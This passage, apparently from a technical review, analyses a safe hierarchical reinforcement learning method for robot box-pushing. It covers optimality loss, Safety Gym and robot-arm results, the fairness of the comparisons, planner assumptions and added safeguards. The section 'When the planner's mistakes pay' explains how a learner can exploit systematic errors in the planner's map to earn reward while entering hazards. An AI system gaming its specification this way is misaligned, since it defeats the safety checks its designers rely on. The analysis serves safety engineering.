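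This kind of loss also occurs in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a learner chooses subtasks and lower-level policies carry them out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward among all policies consistent with a given hierarchy, though it may still be worse than the best policy overall. The paper aims for a weaker kind of optimality, in which each level is optimal given the levels below it, so that each subtask can be solved without reference to the larger task it serves. The SEMDP has a similar tradeoff. Its planner and controller use no information about the box, so a designer can reuse them for other tasks, but they are not adapted to pushing.

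### A route five centimetres too close

Suppose the rule requires the agent to stay at least 0.4 metres from a hazard. The best route to the goal passes 0.45 metres from the hazard and earns a reward of 10. The planner keeps a distance of 0.5 metres, so the agent takes a detour that earns 7.

A perfect filter for the 0.4-metre rule would allow the better route, so by the theorem the best filtered reward is 10. In the SEMDP, no subgoal leads to a path at 0.45 metres, so the most any learner can earn is 7, however long it trains. A constrained learner that issues motor commands could earn 10, though it may never learn to.

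The planner can make a task impossible, which is a much bigger loss than a detour. If two hazards have centres 0.9 metres apart, the midpoint between them is 0.45 metres from each. The rule allows the robot through this gap, but the planner does not, so the robot cannot complete the task if the gap is the only way to the goal.

Whether the wider margin wastes reward depends on how accurately the robot follows its path. If tracking errors can reach 0.1 metres, the route at 0.45 metres may come within 0.35 metres of the hazard. A perfect filter would then block that route too, since an action is safe only if every possible next state is safe. The best safe reward would be 7, and the planner's margin would not reduce it. If errors never exceed 0.03 metres, the route stays at least 0.42 metres away, and the margin reduces the best safe reward by the full 3.

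Errors in perception can also reduce reward. When Yang and colleagues gave the planner exact obstacle positions instead of noisy readings, the omnidirectional robot's average reward more than doubled, from 4.31 to 10.00, still with no violations. The other two robots in this test gained 0.01 and 0.76.

The example assumes the planner keeps its margin exactly, but the original planner doesn't do this during training. At a fixed multiplier of 9, a path can settle at 0.45 metres, as in the one-dimensional example. The learner could then train on the route worth 10 and lose it at test time, when a higher multiplier pushes the path outwards. It would have chosen its subgoals for a route that is no longer available, so it might earn even less than 7.

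### The cost of committing for ten steps

An SEMDP learner also cannot revise its decision partway through a block. If the box slips off the robot at the third of ten motor steps, the robot still follows the outdated path for the remaining seven.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of this loss. A policy may have to stick with each subtask when it runs, and it may also have learned to make choices that suit such commitment. They calculated both effects exactly for a small grid world in which every step costs 1:

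| Policy optimized for | Run with commitment | Run with a new choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | −12 | −11 |
| A new choice at every step | −14 | −8 |

Having to commit to a choice adds four steps in total. Letting the existing policy choose again at every step saves one of them, and optimizing the policy to do so saves the other three. A policy optimized to choose at every step performs worst when it has to commit.

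Liu and Jing prove that in a two-level hierarchy, a policy that is optimal under commitment does at least as well if it can choose again at every step. This suggests running a trained SEMDP policy with shorter blocks. The result applies only approximately, because replanning for the same subgoal may give a different path from the rest of the old one. Planning at every motor step would also take ten times as much planning time as the original schedule.

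### How large can the loss be?

A simple bound follows from adding up the losses at each decision. Let δ be the most reward, including its effect on later rewards, that the best available subgoal gives up compared with the best safe behaviour over the same ten steps. Let β be the discount factor per decision. The learner loses at most δ now, βδ at the next decision and so on, which gives

$$V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)-V^*_{\text{SEMDP}}(s)\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{1-\beta}$$

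The limit is 100δ at β = 0.99 and about 10δ at β = 0.904, which matches a discount of 0.99 per motor step. The bound assumes the worst loss at every decision, so it is far too pessimistic for a robot that passes one awkward hazard and then crosses open floor.

Research on hierarchical reinforcement learning has more general results of this kind. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares the best policy that must act through a given mapping from goals to behaviour with the best policy that doesn't have to. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that four classes of extended actions lose only a bounded amount of value. To apply such results to an SEMDP, a designer would have to estimate δ for the actual planner and floor plan, which is hard because δ depends on the best safe policy.

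### Why a lower ceiling can still win

Training eventually stops, so the comparison depends on how fast each learner improves as well as the best reward it can reach. Suppose two learners start at a reward of 0. One chooses subgoals, can reach at most 7, and halves its distance from that maximum every million steps. The other issues filtered motor commands and can reach 10, but needs ten million steps to halve its distance from its maximum.

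| Training steps | Subgoal learner | Motor-command learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 million | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 17 million | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 60 million | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The subgoal learner is ahead for about 17 million steps. Training a robot in the real world for that many steps could take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

Subgoals should speed up learning, because the learner makes fewer decisions and explores more widely. Liu and Jing found a similar benefit in a four-room simulation where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. Learners that committed to subtasks while collecting data did better than those that chose a subtask again at every step from the start of training.

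The original SEMDP results are consistent with this. Yang and colleagues trained their learner for 9 million steps, after a million for the controller, and gave CPO and two Lagrangian methods 60 million on five of the six pushing tasks. The SEMDP had a higher success rate than all three on each of those five tasks. But it was also given the safety rule in advance, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from easier choices. A fairer comparison would be with a learner that chooses motor commands and has an accurate safety filter. The closest method they tested was Safety Layer, which had to learn its cost function from data.

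A designer may not have to choose between fast learning and a better final policy. In another four-rooms experiment, Liu and Jing kept the commitment while collecting data but trained the policy to choose again at every step. The task had eight subtasks, and each move had a one-in-three chance of going to a randomly chosen neighbouring cell. Trained policies needed 28.9 steps to reach the goal with commitment, 23.4 when they could choose again at every step, and 16.8 when trained by the mixed method.

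The designer of an SEMDP could also add single motor commands to the learner's choices, as Yamada and colleagues did for their robot arm, and send those commands through a safety filter. If the filter were perfect, every safe motion would be available again, including the route at 0.45 metres, and the learner could still use subgoals to cross the floor. But the designer would have to build an accurate filter as well as a planner, and the learner would have more choices to explore.

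## What did the experiments show?

Yang and colleagues tested the SEMDP on six simulated box-pushing tasks and on a real robot arm. In simulation, the SEMDP was much safer than CPO, the most successful baseline, and much more successful than the other four baselines.

### The pushing tasks

The simulated tasks come from Safety Gym. In each one, a robot pushes a box to a goal across a floor with hazard zones and pillars. Level 2 has more obstacles than level 1. The cost is the number of time steps per episode in which the robot's centre is too close to a hazard.

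Yang and colleagues used four robots:

- Point has one actuator for turning and another for moving forwards or backwards.
- Car has two wheels with separate motors.
- Mass can move in any direction. Yang and colleagues created it for these tests.
- Ant walks on four legs with eight joints.

The five baselines were CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, Safety Editor (in which a second policy corrects the first one's actions) and Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO). Each had a limit of zero violating steps per episode, whereas earlier work on Safety Gym allowed 25. Yang and colleagues trained every method with four random seeds and ran each final policy for 50 episodes.

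### Success and violations

The table shows the share of episodes in which the box reached the goal, with the average cost in brackets. Yang and colleagues treat a cost above 10 as unsafe, so the last column gives the most successful baseline, excluding CPO, that stayed below that level.

| Task | SEMDP | CPO | Best other low-cost baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassPush1 | 55% (0.00) | 11% (28.00) | TRPO-Lagrangian, 5% (0.00) |
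| PointPush1 | 84% (0.00) | 77% (5.04) | TRPO-Lagrangian, 8% (1.39) |
| CarPush1 | 88% (0.00) | 83% (14.44) | TRPO-Lagrangian, 11% (3.64) |
| AntPush1 | 79% (0.48) | 2% (9.35) | all four, 0% (0.00) |
| PointPush2 | 57% (0.00) | 40% (27.40) | PPO-Lagrangian, 3% (4.81) |
| CarPush2 | 58% (0.25) | 38% (41.58) | Safety Editor, 1% (1.29) |

CPO learned to push with the Point and Car robots, but its cost stayed far above its budget of zero. The other baselines mostly kept their costs lower but almost never finished the task. Only the SEMDP did well on both measures across all six tasks.

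The method's lead over CPO in success rate could be due to chance on the two easiest tasks, PointPush1 (7 points) and CarPush1 (5 points). Each percentage is based on 200 episodes, 50 for each of four policies, so the margin of error on a difference between two percentages is roughly 7 to 10 points, even before counting differences between training runs. The leads on the other four tasks are too large to be due to chance.

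The safety record is very good but not perfect. An average cost of 0.48 on AntPush1 amounts to 96 violating steps in 200 episodes, which could mean one long stay in a hazard zone or dozens of brief touches. Yang and colleagues claim on the project page that there are no violations when the trained policy runs, but the results for AntPush1 and CarPush2 contradict this. Even where the cost was zero, 200 episodes are too few to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

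Yang and colleagues also measured reward in longer episodes, where a new goal appears whenever the box reaches the old one. The SEMDP earned the most reward on five of the six tasks. On PointPush1, CPO earned slightly more (5.47 compared with 5.29) but averaged 16 violating steps per episode.

PPO-Lagrangian's average reward on PointPush2 was −7.62. The reward is based on distances, so a robot that never completes the task can score this low only by ending up much further from the box or by pushing the box away from the goal. The robot most likely learned to drive away from both the hazards and the box.

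In the Goal tasks, where the robot drives to a target without a box to push, the SEMDP again had the lowest cost of the methods compared. Yang and colleagues describe its reward there only as relatively high, so its advantage seems largest when the robot has to push something.

### What each ablation isolates

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. The table shows average reward, with cost in brackets, and includes plain PPO-Lagrangian for comparison.

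| Version | MassPush1 | PointPush1 | CarPush1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMDP | 4.31 (0.00) | 5.69 (0.00) | 4.57 (0.00) |
| SEMDP, exact obstacle positions | 10.00 (0.00) | 5.70 (0.00) | 5.33 (0.00) |
| SEMDP, fixed multiplier at test time | 8.61 (0.23) | 5.74 (0.14) | 5.66 (0.02) |
| Learned low-level policy instead of the planner | 14.62 (40.25) | −0.87 (24.16) | 0.18 (6.75) |
| PPO-Lagrangian choosing subgoals, no planner | not needed | 0.16 (1.41) | 0.15 (5.58) |
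| PPO-Lagrangian | −2.26 (2.60) | −5.61 (6.61) | −2.34 (3.17) |

The SEMDP succeeded in 55% of episodes on MassPush1, compared with 11% for CPO, even though the Mass robot needs no learned controller. This suggests that the SEMDP's lead does not come only from starting with a tracking controller that can already move the robot.

For Point and Car, Yang and colleagues gave PPO-Lagrangian a trained controller and let it choose subgoals without a planner. Its reward rose from well below zero to just above it, but stayed far below the SEMDP's. This version still had to learn under a zero budget, so the test doesn't show how well subgoals would work for a learner without a safety constraint.

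Neither test covers the Ant, where a trained controller should help most. The SEMDP's controller can already walk when the main training starts, while the baselines must learn to walk, push and avoid hazards all at once, so the gap on AntPush1 (79% to 2%) probably overstates what the planner contributes.

Another version replaced the planner with a low-level policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian, while SAC still chose the subgoals. This policy was trained to reach random targets while avoiding hazards, but it kept coming too close to hazards throughout its own training. On MassPush1, the combination earned more than three times the SEMDP's reward but was too close to a hazard for an average of 40 steps per episode. With the other two robots, it was less safe and much less successful at the task than the SEMDP.

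The experiment supports the conclusion that a low-level policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian isn't good enough. Yang and colleagues conclude more broadly that the system needs a safe trajectory optimizer, but a better training method might produce a good enough low-level policy.

Knowing the exact positions of obstacles helped the Mass robot far more than the other two. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its simple movement, which leaves perception as its main source of error. Better sensing could therefore help a robot that follows its path accurately more than a better learner would.

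In Yang's tests, keeping the multiplier fixed doubled the reward on MassPush1 but caused about one violating step every four episodes. Some projects would accept that tradeoff, but the planner can't guarantee that violations will stay this rare.

Yang also varied the safety margin, the distance from obstacles that the planner aims for, between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. Smaller margins tended to bring more reward and more violations. Yang reports that the SEMDP had more reward and fewer violations than CPO and the two Lagrangian methods at every margin tested. The designer can change the margin without retraining the learner, whereas a constrained learner normally must be retrained for each new budget.

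Small differences in the ablation table deserve little weight. The thesis reports a reward of 4.57 for the SEMDP on CarPush1, while the later comparison by Yang and colleagues reports 6.47, probably from new training runs. Both report identical rewards and costs for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on that task. The difference of 1.9 between the two SEMDP results is larger than the effect of exact positions or a fixed multiplier on the same task. With four seeds, only the large effects are clear, such as those on MassPush1 and the failure of the learned low-level policy.

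### The robot arm

For the real-world test, Yang and colleagues used a Franka Panda arm whose fingertip moved in a plane and pushed a box around hazards and a pillar. They trained the policy in a simulator that matched the real object sizes and robot shape, then transferred it to the arm without further training. A program converted the positions of the real objects into LiDAR readings like those the policy received in simulation. An episode counted as a success if the box reached the goal within 60 time steps.

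| | Successes | Average reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMDP | 8 of 10 | 1.33 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 of 10 | 0.22 | 0 |

The experiments tested both methods on the same ten layouts. The SEMDP failed twice, by running out of time or getting stuck near obstacles. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the fingertip moved towards the box but never pushed it to the goal.

The difference in success is very unlikely to be luck. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand such tests. The safety result is much weaker evidence, because a robot that violates the rule in a quarter of its episodes would still complete ten episodes without a violation about one time in 18.

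Yang and colleagues chose TRPO-Lagrangian because they considered it the best baseline in simulation, where it had low costs but rarely finished a task. CPO would have been a more informative comparison, since it could push the box and its weakness was safety.

The SEMDP's slow planning also matters more on a real robot than in a simulator. A robot that kept moving at 1 metre per second would travel 0.76 metres in the 0.76 seconds it takes to plan, which is more than the 0.5-metre safety margin used in training.

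### How fair was the comparison?

The SEMDP had an important advantage because its planner knew the safety rule in advance, while the baselines had to learn from the cost signal what to avoid. The results therefore show how useful this knowledge is when a designer has it, but not that the SEMDP learns safety better than a CMDP method, since the SEMDP's learner doesn't learn safety.

CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian trained six times as long as the SEMDP on every task except AntPush1, where all methods trained for 10 million steps. Safety Editor and CVPO trained for 10 million steps on every task. Too little training is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results of the three older baselines on the Point, Car and Mass tasks, but it may explain some of the failures with the Ant.

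Yang and colleagues tested the policy each method had at the end of training, which may have hurt the Lagrangian methods' results. As the two-route example showed, a Lagrangian learner can swing between risky and cautious behaviour, so its last policy may be much worse than its best one.

The zero budget also hurt them, but a looser budget might not have helped much. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced the successor to Safety Gym, reports results for eight constrained learners with a budget of 25. The table compares the best learners that stayed within the budget with PPO, which had no safety constraint. Costs are again in brackets.

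| Task | PPO without a constraint | Best learner within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| AntPush1 | 0.46 (47.55) | RCPO, 0.15 (0.00) |
| CarPush1 | 1.13 (181.04) | TRPO-Lagrangian, 1.48 (17.60) |
| CarPush2 | 1.03 (46.87) | CPO, 0.15 (19.03) |

PPO earned very little on these tasks even though it could ignore the hazards. It earned 32.57 on CarGoal1, where the same robot only has to drive to a target. Pushing is evidently hard to learn with motor commands, regardless of the safety budget.

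This suggests that the SEMDP may also have succeeded because subgoals, a trained controller and a longer planning horizon make pushing easier to learn, regardless of how the system handles safety. Yang and colleagues did not report results for an unconstrained learner, so their comparison can't separate these benefits from the effect of the safety handling. A SAC learner that chose subgoals without any obstacle avoidance would be the most useful addition. If it pushed the box no more successfully than the SEMDP, the planner would be providing safety with almost no loss in task performance.

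CPO earned a reward of 4.4 on CarPush1 in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but only 0.89 in *Safety-Gymnasium*. Although the two sets of rewards may not be on exactly the same scale, the difference suggests that Yang and colleagues didn't choose a weak version of CPO, their main competitor.

### Later results on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues described their system as the first safe reinforcement learning method to combine a high success rate with good safety on the pushing tasks. Within months, a method that was not given a cost rule in advance was reported to achieve a similar combination on one of those tasks.

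In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a world model, a neural network that predicts the observations, rewards and costs that follow from a series of actions. They then trained the policy on episodes simulated by this model, with a Lagrangian penalty for predicted cost. With camera images as input, SafeDreamer incurred nearly zero cost on PointPush1 and earned as much reward as DreamerV3, a similar learner without a safety constraint.

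Huang and colleagues' results can't be compared directly with the SEMDP's 84% success rate, because they report reward and cost curves for this task, adjusted the cameras, and changed the state representation to make the model easier to learn. They also set the cost limit at 2 for tasks with camera images. A learned cost model predicts a small cost even in perfectly safe states, so a limit of zero could have ruled out every plan.

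In their experiments on PointPush1, the fastest way to push the box was to wedge the front of the robot into a gap in the middle of the box. The version of SafeDreamer that trained in imagined episodes learned to do this. Two other versions, which searched for a new plan at every decision, had difficulty finding the technique, perhaps because they considered too few plans and looked only a short distance ahead. This supports the SEMDP's division of labour, in which the planner avoids obstacles and the learner works out how to push. However, an SEMDP learner might also have difficulty, because a subgoal specifies where the robot should go but not which way it should face.

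Constrained learners without a world model have also improved. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tested COX-Q on PointPush1 with a cost limit of 10. COX-Q builds on SAC and uses several critics that each predict a range of possible outcomes. It explores actions that might earn more reward, but takes smaller exploratory steps when the predicted cost approaches the limit. Over ten seeds, it earned clearly more reward than four other constrained learners that reuse old data. Its training and testing costs both settled below the limit after some early violations.

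Li and colleagues also looked at why these tasks are difficult. On PointPush1, their method detected a conflict between raising reward and lowering cost in fewer than 2% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, because the obstacles are sparse. The larger problem was that the critics initially underestimated future cost because violations are rare. They call this underestimation the major bottleneck for constrained learning with sparse costs. The SEMDP avoids it because the planner calculates the obstacle cost of a path from a formula. This may explain much of its advantage over the 2023 baselines, and suggests that the advantage will shrink as cost estimation improves.

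Results for the harder tasks are scarcer. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) includes CarPush2, but its learner imitates demonstrations of safe behaviour and isn't told the safety rule. The SEMDP assumes almost the opposite, so the paper's scores would measure something different.

Many recent papers test other tasks. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) use Goal and Circle for their navigation experiments, while *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Goal and Button. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the SEMDP because it also divides control between levels. With a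 cost limit of 40, it reports rewards of 19.6 on PointGoal1 and 18.3 on CarGoal1. These are higher than SafeDreamer's rewards, but SafeDreamer was safer. None of these tasks involves a box, so they don't test the combination of contact and obstacle avoidance that Yang and colleagues designed their system to handle.

The SafeDreamer and COX-Q results weaken the case that constrained learning can't handle PointPush1. But neither set of experiments includes the SEMDP, so it is unknown which method would do best under the same conditions. All the SEMDP scores reported here come from its original developers, who have released their code. An independent team could run it in Safety Gymnasium alongside both newer methods, with the same observations and cost limit. The level 2 tasks would be the most informative, because the SEMDP still failed in more than 40% of episodes on them.

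## When is the embedded planner actually safe, and what would make it safer?

In an SEMDP, the robot stays safe whatever subgoals the learner picks, as long as the planner has accurate obstacle positions and finds a safe path, and the controller follows that path. The pushing experiments met these conditions well enough that violations were rare, but a different robot or floor may not meet them.

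### What the argument assumes

Yang and colleagues make several assumptions about the task, and Yang's thesis adds one about the robot's speed. Together they require the following:

- The robot starts outside the safety margin and nearly at rest.
- The obstacles stay still, and the planner knows roughly where they are.
- The designer knows the cost rule in advance, including which objects the robot may touch.
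- A safe path exists, and the solver finds it.
- The tracking controller follows that path closely.

A short calculation shows how rough and how close these can be. Suppose every waypoint is at least ε′ − s from an obstacle's estimated position, where s is the shortfall that the soft constraint leaves, and neighbouring waypoints are ℓ apart. Let e_robot, e_obs and e_track be the largest errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, in the obstacle's position and in following the path. The robot keeps the required distance ε if

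$$\sqrt{(\epsilon'-s)^2-\ell^2/4}\;-\;e_{\text{robot}}-e_{\text{obs}}-e_{\text{track}}\;\ge\;\epsilon$$

With ε′ = 0.5 metres, a shortfall of 0.005 metres and waypoints 0.2 metres apart, the square root is 0.485 metres. If the task requires 0.4 metres, the three errors must total no more than 0.085 metres.

These conditions have to hold for every plan, not just the first. The robot replans every ten steps, so a guarantee for the whole episode requires each ten-step block to end in a state from which the next plan can also be safe. Control theorists call this recursive feasibility. The original SEMDP does not ensure it, because a robot that starts an episode at rest is usually moving when it first replans.

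### Five causes of violations

Yang and colleagues list five reasons the robot may break the safety rule despite the planner: errors in locating the robot, errors in locating the obstacles, errors in following the path, gaps between waypoints, and the lack of any safe path.

An error in the robot's estimate of its own position matters less if the robot finds obstacles with its own sensor. A robot that is wrong by 0.1 metres about where it is will misplace a hazard by the same 0.1 metres, so the distance between them is still correct. The errors do not cancel if the obstacle positions come from a stored map.

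Errors in locating obstacles often shrink as the robot approaches. Suppose a sensor reports only which 10-degree sector an obstacle is in, so the estimated direction can be off by up to 5 degrees. The sideways error is then up to 0.17 metres at a distance of 2 metres, but only up to 0.04 metres at 0.5 metres. Frequent replanning helps because it lets the robot use its most accurate measurements when it passes closest to obstacles.

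The tracking controller can cut corners even if it always moves exactly towards its target, because that target is at least 0.2 metres ahead. If a path curves around a hazard at a constant distance of 0.5 metres, a robot that always heads straight for a point on the path 0.2 metres away drifts inwards and settles √(0.5² − 0.2²), or 0.46, metres from the hazard. Most of the drift happens within half a metre of travel. This drift alone would use up almost half of the 0.085 metres in the example above.

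At the 0.2-metre spacing that Yang and colleagues use, the path between waypoints comes only about a centimetre closer to an obstacle than the waypoints do, but this difference grows quickly with the spacing. If two waypoints are 0.6 metres apart and each is 0.5 metres from an obstacle, their midpoint is only 0.4 metres away. At 1 metre apart, the line between them can pass through the centre of the obstacle without either waypoint violating the constraint. A planner for a faster robot, with waypoints further apart, should also check the path between them.

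Sometimes there is no safe path. Someone may have pushed the robot into the margin, or the robot may be moving too fast to stay out of it.

The list leaves out the solver, which can return an unsafe path when a safe one exists, and planning time, during which a real robot may keep moving.

### Stopping takes distance

Because the planner ignores the robot's current velocity, it may detect an obstacle too late for the robot to stop safely. A robot moving at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, this is 0.25 metres. Suppose the robot is heading straight for the centre of a hazard and the planner runs again when it is 0.6 metres away. The robot is outside the 0.5-metre margin, so the planner treats the situation as normal and counts staying in place as a safe path. But even at full braking,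 the robot stops 0.35 metres from the centre, which violates a minimum distance of 0.4 metres. Turning away without slowing down would be worse. With the same limit on sideways acceleration, the robot's turning circle has a radius of 0.5 metres, and it would pass within 0.28 metres of the centre.

The fastest speed at which a robot can approach an obstacle head-on from distance d and still stop in time is

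$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{2a\,(d-\epsilon)}$$

At the edge of the 0.5-metre margin this is 0.63 metres per second, and it falls to zero at 0.4 metres. "Nearly at rest" is therefore stricter than necessary far from obstacles, but the robot does have to be slow near them.

A designer could widen the margin to include the stopping distance. For the robot above, ε′ would have to be at least 0.65 metres before allowing for any other error, which would close every gap between obstacles whose centres are less than 1.3 metres apart. Limiting the speed would keep more gaps open, because halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot needs only about 0.06 metres to stop. However, the tracking controller does not use the planned velocities, so the designer would have to build the speed limit into the controller.

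Yang and colleagues suggest a planner that takes the robot's dynamics into account. It would start each path at the robot's current velocity and limit acceleration, so the robot would begin to brake or turn earlier. The zero costs in most of their simulated tests suggest that braking distance was not a serious problem there, but they are weak evidence about a heavier or faster machine.

### When the planner's mistakes pay

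Without a cost signal, an SEMDP learner can exploit errors in the planner's map. Suppose the planner places a hazard 0.3 metres to the left of where it really is, and so treats part of the real hazard as free floor. A path around the whole hazard earns a reward of 7, while a path through the unmarked part earns 8 but spends five motor steps inside the hazard. An SEMDP learner that trains long enough will choose the second path, because 8 is the highest reward available in the problem the designer specified. A constrained learner that measured those five steps would have an incentive to take the detour.

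This also makes a planner harder to test. If one subgoal in a hundred leads to a planning error that earns extra reward, random subgoals will trigger the error about 1% of the time. A trained learner might choose that subgoal whenever it is available, since training reinforces choices that earn more reward. The violation rate under random subgoals may therefore be far below the rate after training.

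The dangerous errors are systematic ones, because they recur in states the learner can recognize, so it can learn to exploit them. An error that changes at random from one plan to the next can still cause violations, but the learner can't exploit it because it can't tell when the error will occur. A learner that trains only in simulation, like the one for the robot arm, also can't learn to exploit errors that appear only in the real sensors, though it could if it continued to train on the real robot.

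### Bringing back a penalty

The simplest second safeguard is to subtract a penalty w from the reward for every motor step that breaks the safety rule. The path through the hazard is then worth 8 − 5w, so the detour is better if w is above 0.2. If the planner never fails, the penalty never applies, so the best policy and its reward are unchanged.

The penalty brings back some of the difficulties of constrained training. The designer has to choose w, and the value of 0.2 depends on how much reward the shortcut brings. The planner makes violations rare, so the critic has few examples to learn the penalty from. The penalty also has to be measured independently of the planner's map. If the program calculates it from the same misplaced hazard, the shortcut incurs no penalty. A simulator has the true positions, but a real robot would need another source, such as a contact sensor or an overhead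 camera.

A correction penalty, applied to the learner when the path ends far from the subgoal, needs no extra sensor. But it can reduce reward even when the planner works perfectly, and it would not help with the misplaced hazard, because the planner finds a path through that hazard without correcting anything.

*OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on penalties for planner trouble. It trains a SAC learner to choose subgoals up to 1.35 metres away for a simulated robot among fixed and moving obstacles. A predictive controller, which plans 1.5 seconds ahead and replans every 0.1 seconds, drives the robot towards each subgoal. The controller models the robot's speed and its limits on acceleration, and uses a control barrier function to limit how quickly the robot may use up its remaining safe distance. A simple version with a rate of 2 per second would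 allow a robot 0.3 metres from the safety margin to approach it at no more than 0.6 metres per second.

Unlike the SEMDP, this system keeps a penalty for collisions. It also penalizes emergency stops and calls in which the controller's solver fails, and the learner receives a signal showing whether any call has failed since the last subgoal. The table shows success rates, averaged over three training runs, for versions with and without these last two features.

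| Penalty for solver failures | Learner informed of failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 76.5% |
| yes | no | 69.9% |
| no | no | 71.6% |

The penalty alone did not help. The difference of 1.7 points between the last two rows is small enough to be chance, although the order was the same in all three runs. Telling the learner about failures made a larger difference. This may be because the controller starts each search from its previous solution, so the robot's next movement depends on something the learner otherwise cannot observe. Hajizadeh and colleagues did not test the failure information without the penalty or remove the collision penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what a pure SEMDP learner would do in their environment.

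Safety can also enter the choice of subgoal through a learned model. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a network estimates the probability that a proposed subgoal is safe, and the learner's training loss rewards a high probability. This pushes subgoals away from the boundary of the unsafe region. However, a safe subgoal can lie behind an obstacle, so that the lower level has to find a long way around. The paper therefore also describes a version with a second critic that estimates the future cost of pursuing each subgoal. An SEMDP planner already handles the detour, so the second critic would be the more useful of the two additions there, as a check on the planner.

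### Plans that end in a stop

Penalties can discourage violations but cannot rule them out. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) checks each plan before the robot carries it out. The learner chooses the parameters of a short trajectory that starts at the robot's current velocity and ends with a braking manoeuvre. The safeguard then calculates a reachable set, which contains every position the robot could occupy during that trajectory, allowing for tracking errors. If the set touches an obstacle, the safeguard looks for safe parameters, and if it finds none, the robot continues with its previous plan.

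Suppose a car moves at 1 metre per second, has 1 metre of free floor ahead, and chooses a new plan every half second. It brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stays within 0.1 metres of its planned position. The plan "keep this speed for half a second, then brake" uses up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.85 metres, so the safeguard accepts it. Half a second later, the same choice would take the car up to 1.35 metres from its start, so the safeguard rejects it. If no better option exists, the car carries out the braking part of the first plan and stops within the 0.85 metres already checked.

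Every accepted plan in RTS ends in a safe stop, so the robot still has a safe plan if the next search fails. The SEMDP lacks this property, called recursive feasibility. The learner in RTS needs no collision penalty, and omitting it is better justified than in the SEMDP because the check covers the whole movement. But the argument still depends on a correct bound on the tracking error and on obstacles that stay still. The tests used a simulated cart-pole, car and quadrotor, all in static environments.

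The same idea would suit the SEMDP well. The learner could keep choosing subgoals, while the planner produced paths that begin at the current velocity, end at rest and pass a separate check. The main difficulty is that the SEMDP's tracking controller trains on an empty floor, and a robot pushing a box may turn and brake quite differently, so the designer would have to measure the tracking error during pushing. A large error bound would widen the reachable sets and rule out narrow gaps that the robot could usually pass through.

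### Choosing among certified controllers

Another design restricts the learner to controllers that a designer has already analysed. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a simulated quadcopter that must reach a hover position. At each step, the learner picks feedback gains from a finite list, rather than a motor command or a subgoal. The gains determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors in position, velocity and other quantities. Aggressive gains may suit a large error, with gentler ones for the final hover.

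The safety argument uses a Lyapunov function for each set of gains k,

$$V_k(z)=z^{\top}P(k)\,z$$

where z is the list of tracking errors and P(k) is a matrix that depends on the gains. If each set of gains is stable on its own and the reference path is smooth enough, V_k decreases whenever the errors are large. A region of the form V_k ≤ ρ, with ρ large enough, is then forward invariant, meaning that the quadcopter never leaves it once it is inside.

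Tsai and colleagues claim that the quadcopter is safe in whatever order the learner picks the gains, but their proof treats one set of gains at a time. Each set has its own matrix P(k) and so its own safe region. Suppose there are only two errors, x and y. Gains A keep the state inside x² + 4y² ≤ 4, and gains B keep it inside 4x² + y² ≤ 4. At (2, 0), on the edge of A's region, 4x² + y² equals 16. If the learner switches to B there, B's Lyapunov function guarantees only that 4x² + y² stays at or below 16, which allows y to reach 4. Switching back to A at (0, 4) would then allow x to reach 8. Switching at the wrong times between controllers that are each stable can make the system unstable, and separate Lyapunov functions do not rule this out.

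One remedy is to find a single Lyapunov function that works for every set of gains. Another is to make the learner wait after each switch until the errors are small enough. The reward in this system penalizes switching, which discourages rapid changes but does not prevent them. Tsai and colleagues report that every policy they evaluated stayed safe in simulation with disturbances, so the gap may not matter for their gains.

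The approach is attractive where safety means keeping an error small, as in hovering or balancing. It needs no solver to correct actions while the robot runs. It would be harder to use for box-pushing, because the safe region would have to exclude every hazard on the floor and the list of controllers would have to be varied enough to get around them.

### Estimating the safety of a subgoal

A designer who has no model of the robot's movements can still try to learn how risky each multi-step behaviour is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does this for options, the multi-step actions that correspond to SEMDP subgoals. A logic program gives the probability that each single step is safe, and a safety critic learns the probability that the whole option is safe. If an option has ten steps that are each safe with probability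 0.99, the critic should learn a value of 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

The critic learns one step at a time. After each step, it multiplies the safety of that step by its own estimate for the rest of the option, or by 1 if the option has ended, and moves its old estimate towards the result. The shield then changes the learner's probability of choosing option o in state s from Π(o | s) to

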